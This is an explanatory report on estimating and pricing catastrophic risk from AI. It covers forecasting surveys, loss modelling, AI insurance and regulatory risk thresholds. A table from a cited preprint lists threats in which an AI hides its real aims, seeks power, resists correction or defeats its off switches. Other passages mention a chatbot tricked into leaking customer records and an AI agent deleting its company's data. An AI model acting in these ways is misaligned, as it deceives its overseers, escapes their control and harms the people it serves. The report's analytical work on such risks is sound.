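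*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* modeled several scenarios and put the risk from loss of control at about 6% if AGI arrives by 2070. It estimated another 6% for other AGI-related catastrophes, which Carlsmith's figure leaves out. The conditional estimates of 5.3%, 6% and 7.9% are close together, but they come from people who had read much of the same literature, so they only weakly confirm one another.

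The most recent of these models is a preprint from June 2026 that estimates the risk up to 2070 with a bow-tie diagram. It has six threats on the left, each with two or three barriers:

| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that each barrier fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
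| AI hides its real aims | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| AI defeats its off switches | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
| People use AI as a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

The products add up to about 12.4%. In a simulation that draws each input from a range, the median chance of losing control is 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. These figures aren't probabilities of extinction, because a second set of barriers stands between losing control and the worst consequences.

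The inputs are expert judgements and, often, the modellers' inferences from them. According to the appendix, no source directly gives the figures for many of the ranges. For example, the estimate that containment fails 60% of the time draws on role-playing games in which one person pretends to be an AI and tries to persuade another to release it. The preprint describes its result as consistent with expert surveys, but some of those surveys were also sources for its inputs.

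The interval is misleadingly narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high values for some mostly cancel low values for others. But if the experts are too optimistic about one barrier, they are probably too optimistic about several. Setting all the inputs to the bottom of their published ranges gives about 4%, and setting them all to the top gives about 30%. The number of barriers also matters. Misuse is the least likely threat to arise but makes the second-largest contribution because it has only two barriers. Adding a third barrier that failed half the time would halve that contribution.

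The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 *if* people lose control, and concludes that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. Its inputs don't support this. They give a figure close to 1.85 only when multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that step, the six consequences add up to about 14, which is more than the scale allows.

### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

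The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the chances of various global disasters and discuss their answers. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, from all causes. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at about 1%. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that both extinction estimates are below the philosopher Toby Ord's 16%. For AI alone, the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and the experts' was higher, according to EA Crux Project's *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*.

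*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that discussion did little to reduce the two groups' disagreement about the danger, although they agreed on many predictions about AI itself. It suggests that the superforecasters had a more general distrust of arguments for AI risk. If so, showing them faster progress in AI might not change their minds.

The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so it is now a limited guide to opinion. One participant also suspected that many others had treated estimates of around 10% from Ord and Carlsmith, which the background material mentioned, as the most extreme answer they could respectably give. The incentive to be accurate is also weaker because no one can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction.

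Later surveys have not produced agreement. A 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. In another survey, about 60 self-selected respondents gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. The results depend heavily on who takes part. Carlsmith expects a similar distortion in his own judgement, because the people he talks to most about AI risk worry about it far more than average.

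After seeing the superforecasters' answers to his premises, he lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards theirs, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and their record is less well established on long-range questions. These reasons are fair, but he has no long-range record either.

A later project tried to make the dispute easier to test. At the start, its sceptics gave a median estimate of 0.1% for an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, and its concerned participants gave 25%. Over eight weeks, the two groups looked for events that would most change their estimates, mostly ones whose outcomes would be known by 2030. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon, but these events could at least show whether participants revise their views as they said they would.

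### When the reasoning may be wrong

A very low estimate has a further weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability is:

```
P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound)  × P(sound)
            + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)
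```

Suppose a model's estimate of the risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The case where the model is sound contributes just under one in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. The total is therefore about a hundred times the model's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the model's calculation more precise would hardly change it.

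Assuming a 1% chance of a serious flaw in an argument is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. An argument can also fail because its background theory is wrong or because its model leaves out something important. If there is a 99% chance that the theory is adequate, a 95% chance that the model is adequate, and a 99% chance that the calculations are correct, the chance of at least one flaw is about 7%.

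Ord and colleagues mean their argument to apply to any unlikely disaster with very high stakes, such as a large asteroid impact. They test it on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence by itself.

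The weak point of this calculation is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. In the example, the 1% is a guess, and if the right figure were also one in a million, a flaw would make no difference. Someone could use a large guess to make almost any activity look dangerous. It is better to look for a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in ten thousand, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a million. Finding an independent argument is difficult for AI because most arguments for safety rely on similar assumptions about how future systems will behave.

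The correction makes little difference to estimates like Carlsmith's. If there is a 20% chance that his reasoning is flawed, his 5% becomes 4.2% if the risk in that case is 1%, or 8% if it is 20%. The correction matters more for the 0.2% that results from multiplying the superforecasters' medians. A 10% chance that this reasoning is flawed, with a 10% risk in that case, would raise the total to 1.2%. A superforecaster could fairly reply that a considered overall judgement, such as their 1%, already allows for mistakes, unlike the result of a multiplication.

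The same reasoning lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Someone may have an argument that disaster is 99% likely, but think there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case they would put the risk at 20%. Their overall estimate should then be about 91%.

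## Putting a price on harm from AI

Deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster requires an estimate of the harm it would do as well as its probability. To compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent, a decision maker has to state both in the same unit, usually money. The estimate of harm depends on who makes it, because a company considers its own losses from an incident, while a government should consider everyone's.

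### What an incident costs a company

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method that companies use to estimate their losses from computer-security incidents. Its definitions are in The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1*, the standard of an industry consortium with more than 800 members. Annual loss is the loss event frequency, or how many harmful incidents the company expects in a year, times the loss magnitude, or what each one costs. The frequency breaks down further:

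```
contacts per year    × chance that the person acts   = attempts per year
attempts per year    × chance that an attempt works  = loss events per year
loss events per year × loss per event                = annual loss
```

Suppose a retailer's AI assistant has 2,000 conversations a year with people who would steal customer data if it looked easy. In 10% of them, the person tries to trick the assistant into revealing other customers' records. One try in 20 works, and each leak costs $3,000 to investigate and repair.

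2,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × $3,000 = $30,000 a year

The Open Group calls this the primary loss. It usually consists of lost productivity, the cost of responding and the cost of replacing what was damaged. Customers or regulators may then act against the company, causing a secondary loss through fines, court judgments, a worse reputation or a weaker competitive position. If 2% of the leaks provoke such a reaction, at an average cost of $500,000, the secondary loss is $100,000 a year. These reactions happen only about once in five years but account for more than three quarters of the $130,000 total.

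Analysts can skip factors they do not need. A company that has counted ten leaks a year can start from that number. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) recommends estimating contacts and the chance of action only if a safeguard would change one of them or the decision maker asks for them.

The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the attacker's capability relative to the company's defences. The same defences that stopped 95% of attempts last year may stop only 80% once attackers have better AI tools. The share of attempts that succeed then rises from 5% to 20%, and the annual loss quadruples.

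The Open Group also assumes that the factors are independent, which can make the result too low, as in other risk models.

### Adapting FAIR to AI

AI can cause losses without any attacker, and FAIR can include these because The Open Group counts errors and failures as threats. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, describes two cases of false statements by AI. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in its search results described a nonexistent lawsuit against the company. An estimate of the loss magnitude for "false statement by AI" based on just one of these cases would be very misleading.

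The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* adapts the method to generative AI in five steps. A company identifies how AI exposes it to loss, such as through employees using AI tools without permission. It then writes scenarios, quantifies them, finds what drives the risk in each and compares possible safeguards. The playbook's sample result is a 5% chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million.

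The expected annual loss in that example is $250,000. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and halves the probability would save $125,000, so it would be worth buying. If the true probability is 3%, the same safeguard would save only $75,000, which is less than it costs. Few companies could tell 3% from 5% for something that has never happened to them, so it would be better to report a range, as The Open Group recommends.

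*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) adds legal losses, such as fines for unfair treatment or privacy violations, to the secondary losses in FAIR. It proposes estimating fines by studying how a regulator has punished companies before, instead of guessing. Value at risk is the loss a company will exceed only with a stated probability, such as 5%. It doesn't measure how far losses could exceed that amount, so a company that would lose slightly more in the worst 5% of years can have the same value at risk as one that would go bankrupt.

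### Lives, time and what money leaves out

Governments also have to put a price on deaths. The usual measure is the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies routinely use values of about $10 million or more, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which cites the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation. The estimate of $120 billion for 10,000 expected deaths from bioterrorism comes to $12 million per death.

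The measure works best for small risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of US output per person. Avoiding a 50% risk would be worth $5 million, which few people could pay.

Economists also discount future losses, because money invested today will grow and people in the future will probably be richer. A loss of $1 billion in 50 years counts as $608 million today at a discount rate of 1% a year, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. The choice of rate can matter more than anything else in an estimate of distant harm. Discounting lives is harder to justify than discounting money, because a death in 50 years is not obviously less bad than a death now.

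A total in dollars does not show who loses or whether the damage can be repaired. Taking a billion dollars from poor households does much more harm than cutting a billion dollars from the value of one technology company. Money can replace a stolen deposit, but not a life or permanently lost political freedom. For extinction, a dollar total means little. Valuing 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion, about 110 times the country's annual output, and leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

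### How much to spend on preventing extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, avoids part of this problem by asking what people alive today would pay to reduce their own risk of death. He assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, and that after ten years it either kills everyone or doesn't. At his baseline values, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this result.

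| Assumption | Baseline | Alternative | Best spending per year with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP |
| | | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| | | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
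| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |
| People in future generations who count | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from ranges, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion for the United States. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

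Jones's baseline figures are inconsistent, however. He calculates that removing *all* the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and, by his own figures, removes only two thirds of the removable risk, lowering the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The inconsistency appears to arise because his formula counts the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is included, the first dollar buys about 42 cents of benefit at the baseline values, and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

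A break-even calculation is easier to check. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, that is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, which is about a sixtieth of a 5% risk or 85% of a 0.1% risk.

The answer therefore depends mostly on the size of the risk and on how much spending can reduce it. Forecasters' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. There is even less evidence about what spending would achieve, since nobody has spent close to these amounts on AI safety.

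Using a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the danger is as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes. But they compare risky AI with AI that is certain to be safe, so the payment removes the whole risk. Their result is therefore an upper limit on what safety is worth, and a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on research that might fail. They also assume that the economy will grow by 30% a year if AI goes well, which makes the future more valuable to protect.

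### When the average depends on the largest loss

Estimates of expected loss assume that the average loss is finite. For some kinds of loss, the average depends almost entirely on very rare events. The Open Group notes that most losses from information systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. A Pareto distribution is a common model for such losses. If the smallest possible loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds $x million is 1/x^a, where a lower exponent *a* makes large losses more common. The mean is a/(a − 1) million dollars if *a* is above 1.

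| Exponent | Mean loss | Chance of more than $10 million | Chance of more than $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 7.9% | 0.05% |
| 1 | Infinite | 10% | 0.1% |

With an exponent of 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million add $2.3 million to the mean. Losses between $10 million and $100 million are a tenth as common but ten times as large, so they also add $2.3 million, as does every tenfold range after that. The sum therefore grows without limit. Real losses are limited, at the very least by the world's wealth, but the mean then depends on the limit the analyst chooses. With an exponent of 0.8, the mean is about $16 million if no loss can exceed $1 billion and $75 million if no loss can exceed $1 trillion.

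A short record of losses is little help in choosing the exponent. If the true value is 1.1, half of the $11 million mean comes from losses above $1 billion, and only one loss in 2,000 is that large. A record of 20 losses has a 99% chance of containing none of them, so its average will usually be much too low. Estimating the exponent from how all the recorded losses are distributed works better, but with 20 losses the margin of error is still about ±0.5. The data would be consistent with a mean below $3 million or an infinite one. Distinguishing 1.1 from 1 with reasonable confidence would take about 500 losses.

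AI losses would also have to come from systems similar enough to compare. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study in which Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits. Reported cases grew by 30% to 62% a year, depending on the database. Eling warns against treating these figures as estimates of loss, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting.

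### How insurers price and limit AI cover

Insurers deal with extreme losses by capping what they pay. With a limit of $50 million per claim, the average payment in the Pareto example is $2.0 million for an exponent of 2, $4.2 million for 1.1 and $4.9 million for 1. The insurer can set a premium without knowing which exponent is right, but someone else must bear the losses above the limit.

AI insurance policies have low limits compared with what large developers might owe. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have a reason to give high estimates because they sell this kind of cover, but AI developers also describe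 a gap. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its share offering that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The company's insurance also did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

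To set a premium, an insurer normally starts with past claims and adds a margin for expenses, profit and uncertainty. AI has few past claims, so insurers often run simulations to measure how often a model makes errors. Suppose a model makes two costly errors in 10,000 simulated transactions, and the customer expects a million real ones a year. At $500 per error, the expected loss is $100,000, and a 40% margin brings the premium to $140,000. But two errors are consistent with a true expected loss from $12,000 to $360,000. The test is also little use for failures too rare to appear in it, and it goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

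Eling recommends using scenarios to price AI insurance and keeping the coverage narrow, with conservative limits. Existing scenario models are not ready for this, and Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions directly on the figures from their own model.

Most insurance for AI losses is still "silent", which means that an ordinary policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), general liability insurance may cover an accident involving an autonomous vehicle, for example, and employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool.

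Insurers began to restrict this cover in 2025 and 2026. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies, according to aicentral, which cites the Financial Times. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains their scope:

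| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Claims under cover for products and completed work |

WR Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is broader and applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. These are filings with regulators, so they do not show how many customers have lost cover. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

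Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI and fraud that uses deepfakes. But a company with $5 million of cyber insurance may have only $500,000 of cover for an AI claim, and the policy may not pay at all if the company's own AI agent deletes its data, because nobody broke in. Some specialist AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain.

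### One model, thousands of claims

Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. It expects 10 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will get between 7 and 13 in most years, and more than 20 is very unlikely, so $200 million will nearly always be enough to cover a year's claims.

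Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and make a claim only if that model fails, which has a 1% chance each year. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. Selling more policies makes total claims more predictable when they are independent, but here it only increases what the insurer owes if the model fails.

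Even a small shared risk can expose an insurer to a large loss. If nine tenths of each customer's risk is independent and a tenth comes from the model they all use, the insurer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $10 billion. Spreading the customers evenly over four models would reduce the cost of one model's failure to $2.5 billion. This helps less if the models share a flaw because their developers trained them in similar ways.

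Businesses rely on a small number of models, mainly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he was worried about a failure that causes thousands of claims at once. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that AI can also repeat a mistake across all of one company's customers before anyone notices. Some insurers therefore exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, which leaves out the losses that businesses would find hardest to bear.

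### Losses that nobody charges to the company

FAIR measures only a company's own losses, so it leaves out harm to other people unless they can make the company pay. The gap between the company's loss and society's is largest for catastrophes. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected loss to society is $100 million. A developer with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million. Victims or taxpayers bear the rest, which is at least $90 million.

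A safeguard that costs $30 million and removes the danger is a bargain for society, but it saves the developer only $10 million. The developer's incentive may be even weaker, because victims have to prove in court who caused the harm. Anthropic's prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover others' losses without an upper limit, though these are worth no more than the assets behind them.

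Private losses can also be larger than social ones. If customers leave a company after an incident and buy the same service from a competitor, the company loses revenue but society loses little. Similarly, a fine moves money from the company to the government. Adding up the FAIR estimates of every company in a country would therefore not give the country's loss.

Insurance could narrow the gap, since an insurer can refuse cover to a company with poor safeguards or charge it more. The effect depends on the policy's limit. If the limit is $50 million, the insurer's expected payment for the catastrophe in the example is only $50,000, so it has little reason to pay for a thorough inspection. Insurance might also lead companies to hide problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes use safety issues reported inside a company to deny cover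 to its directors. That might discourage people from writing such reports, though it might also make directors take them more seriously.

Some people in the industry want the US government to pay for losses above what companies and insurers can cover. This would protect victims, but unless the government charged developers for it, their incentive to prevent such losses would stay as weak as before. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests the more modest step of requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as the government already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. The prices would be no more reliable than the probabilities they were based on, but if several insurers priced the same scenario separately, the government could at least see how much they disagreed.

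## Comparing a risk estimate with a limit

Somebody has to decide how much risk is too much before an estimate of annual damage can help settle whether a developer should release a model or a government should allow it. A **risk tolerance** is the greatest risk that an organisation or society has said it will accept. A usable tolerance specifies a harm, a probability and a period, for example "at most a 0.1% chance per year of an AI-enabled attack that does more than $10 billion of damage".

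Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. In most industries that use one, a company estimates the risk of an activity and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again.

### Limits in other industries

The US nuclear objectives below come from the NRC, the country's nuclear regulator. Koessler and colleagues collected the other figures from regulators and surveys.

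| Field | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, US | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| Nuclear power, UK | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| Nuclear power, US | Prompt death of an average person near a plant in a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
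| Nuclear power, US | Death from cancer due to a nearby plant | 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes |
| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

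The aviation figure of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall aim is less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

The US nuclear objectives limit the risk from reactors relative to other risks. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, for example, reactor accidents should add no more than a 1 in 2 million annual risk of death for people near a plant. The objectives are not regulations, but they have influenced the NRC's decisions about when to require improvements at existing plants.

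When a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". They can reject a further safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A safeguard that costs $2 million and prevents $1.5 million of expected harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator might still have to install it. Critics say this rule is vague and stifles innovation.

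Some regulators are especially strict about large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million a year for one that kills 100.

The total risk a limit allows also depends on what the limit covers. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then replaced these separate limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. For AI, a limit of 0.1% a year for each developer would let ten developers create a combined risk of about 1% a year.

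Regulators have mostly chosen their limits by copying other industries, and some have looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving. Copying gives strange results for AI, as a British and a Dutch rule illustrate. Neither was designed with extinction in mind. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. As a risk of death to any one person, this is fifty times the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable, but only half the level they call unacceptable. The Dutch rule, extended to eight billion deaths, gives a far stricter limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, which is far too low for any analysis to verify.

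Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. That analysis will be difficult too. Maritime regulators, who have tried this approach, used aviation to derive an acceptable ratio of benefit to deaths and measured the benefit by company revenue. Revenue would leave out much of what AI might contribute to basic science.

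### An estimate that both meets and breaks the limit

Suppose the limit on some catastrophe is 0.1% a year, and analysts give its yearly probability a 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Suppose also that their uncertainty is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. Then:

```
median = √(0.00001 × 0.01)                ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%
σ      = ln(0.01 / 0.00001) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 2.1
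mean   = median × e^(σ²/2)                ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29%
```

| Statistic | Value | Compared with a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.03% | Meets it easily |
| Mean | 0.29% | Nearly three times too high |
| 95th percentile | 1% | Ten times too high |

A developer could truthfully report that the risk is probably below the limit, since there is only a 29% chance that the true value is above 0.1%. A regulator could use the same analysis to report that the expected risk is almost three times the limit. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to specify which statistic it applies to.

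A good reason to use the mean is that it gives analysts' overall chance of the event happening this year when they are unsure of its probability. The median would stay the same even if every value above it doubled. But the mean depends heavily on the highest values, which are usually the least reliable part of the estimate. A limit on the 95th percentile is more cautious and may suit irreversible harms.

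Better evidence can also change whether an estimate meets the limit, even if the system doesn't change. If research narrowed the interval to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the median would still be 0.03%, but the mean would fall to 0.04%, which is within the limit. This would be a legitimate way to meet the limit if the research were sound, but a developer can't count on it, because the research might instead show that the true probability is close to 1%.

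### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Safety frameworks mostly rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Their main reason is that testers can measure what a model can do much more reliably than anyone can estimate the resulting harm.

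The invented extortion case from earlier, with a baseline of $200 million a year, shows how this could work. Suppose a government will accept at most $250 million a year of additional damage due to AI, and a risk model gives these results:

| Share of a hacking benchmark that AI can solve | Annual damage | Amount due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $240 million | $40 million |
| 40% | $330 million | $130 million |
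| 60% | $540 million | $340 million |

The damage passes the limit somewhere between 40% and 60%. A developer that wanted a safety margin could set its capability threshold at 40% and require stronger safeguards for any model that scored higher.

This approach has advantages over choosing a capability threshold by intuition. Companies can use the same unit of harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they don't accidentally tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. They also have to decide how much risk is acceptable before they have a finished model they want to sell. The estimate accounts for how likely the harm is, whereas Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm.

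But errors in the estimate carry over to the capability threshold. If AI causes three times as much damage as the model estimates, an AI that solves 40% of the benchmark adds $390 million in damage a year, well over the limit. A 40% threshold would then be too high, even if the developer could test for it precisely.

Capability thresholds go out of date, which is a reason to also compare risk estimates with the limit directly. Suppose the number of criminal groups doubles for reasons unrelated to AI. All the figures in the table double too, and an AI that solves 40% of the benchmark now adds $260 million a year. It exceeds the limit, although neither its score nor the capability threshold has changed. A new risk estimate would show this. Comparing estimates with the limit directly also leaves companies free to find the cheapest safeguard that works, and it is the usual practice in other industries.

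The argument against a strict limit is that it would give companies a strong incentive to produce low estimates. SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes gave estimates more than a factor of ten apart for how much AI increased the risk of ransomware, so a company could pass or fail depending on which panel it used. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use outside assessors and ask different people about different steps of an attack. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, but they would give thresholds more weight if estimates became more reliable. An estimate above the limit might oblige a company to pay for further tests by outsiders, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release.

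This seems right for cyber and biological misuse, where the estimates are still so uncertain that a strict rule would mostly reward companies for choosing experts who rate the risk low. Someone has to set the limit, though, and Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to do so because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

For harms that already exist without AI, the limit usually applies to the increase in risk, and it should be an absolute amount. A rise from 10% to 11% adds ten times as much risk as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though the latter doubles the risk. The baseline also matters, because if each new model is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points compared with the best model already on the market, ten releases could add a whole percentage point without any of them breaking the limit.

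### Thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in January 2026, reviews the cyber thresholds in companies' frameworks. Most describe capabilities. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The researchers found five common weaknesses:

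- Many thresholds concentrate on new and spectacular kinds of attack, and could miss AI's gradual effect on ordinary crime.
- They divide models into safe and dangerous at a fixed point, with no probabilities.
- They use words such as "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them.
- They often compare a new model with existing AI instead of with no AI, so people may gradually come to accept an intolerable risk.
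- They often leave unclear whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert.

The objection to fixed cut-offs is weaker than the others, because a company that estimates risk as a probability still needs a cut-off to decide whether to release a model.

A few thresholds contained numbers. The AI company Magic used a tenfold drop in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta referred to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of productivity on important hacking tasks, but the company later removed it. These numbers all measure how much AI helps an attacker, not the probability of harm.

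The researchers propose using Bayesian networks to turn such thresholds into estimates. Their sample threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, or shifts the threat rapidly or dramatically. They break this into areas such as finding software flaws, stealing passwords and deceiving people, then work through phishing, one form of deception. The network links variables such as AI's language ability and the quality of email filters to the final event, in which an employee opens a malicious email.

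A phishing study shows why both attack and defence belong in the network. In the study, 54% of people clicked on links in phishing emails from an automated AI system, about the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If a filter did equally well in practice, 1,000 AI-written emails would lead to about 15 clicks instead of 540, fewer than the 120 from unfiltered traditional phishing. A test of how persuasively AI writes is therefore of little use for estimating the damage without information about the filter.

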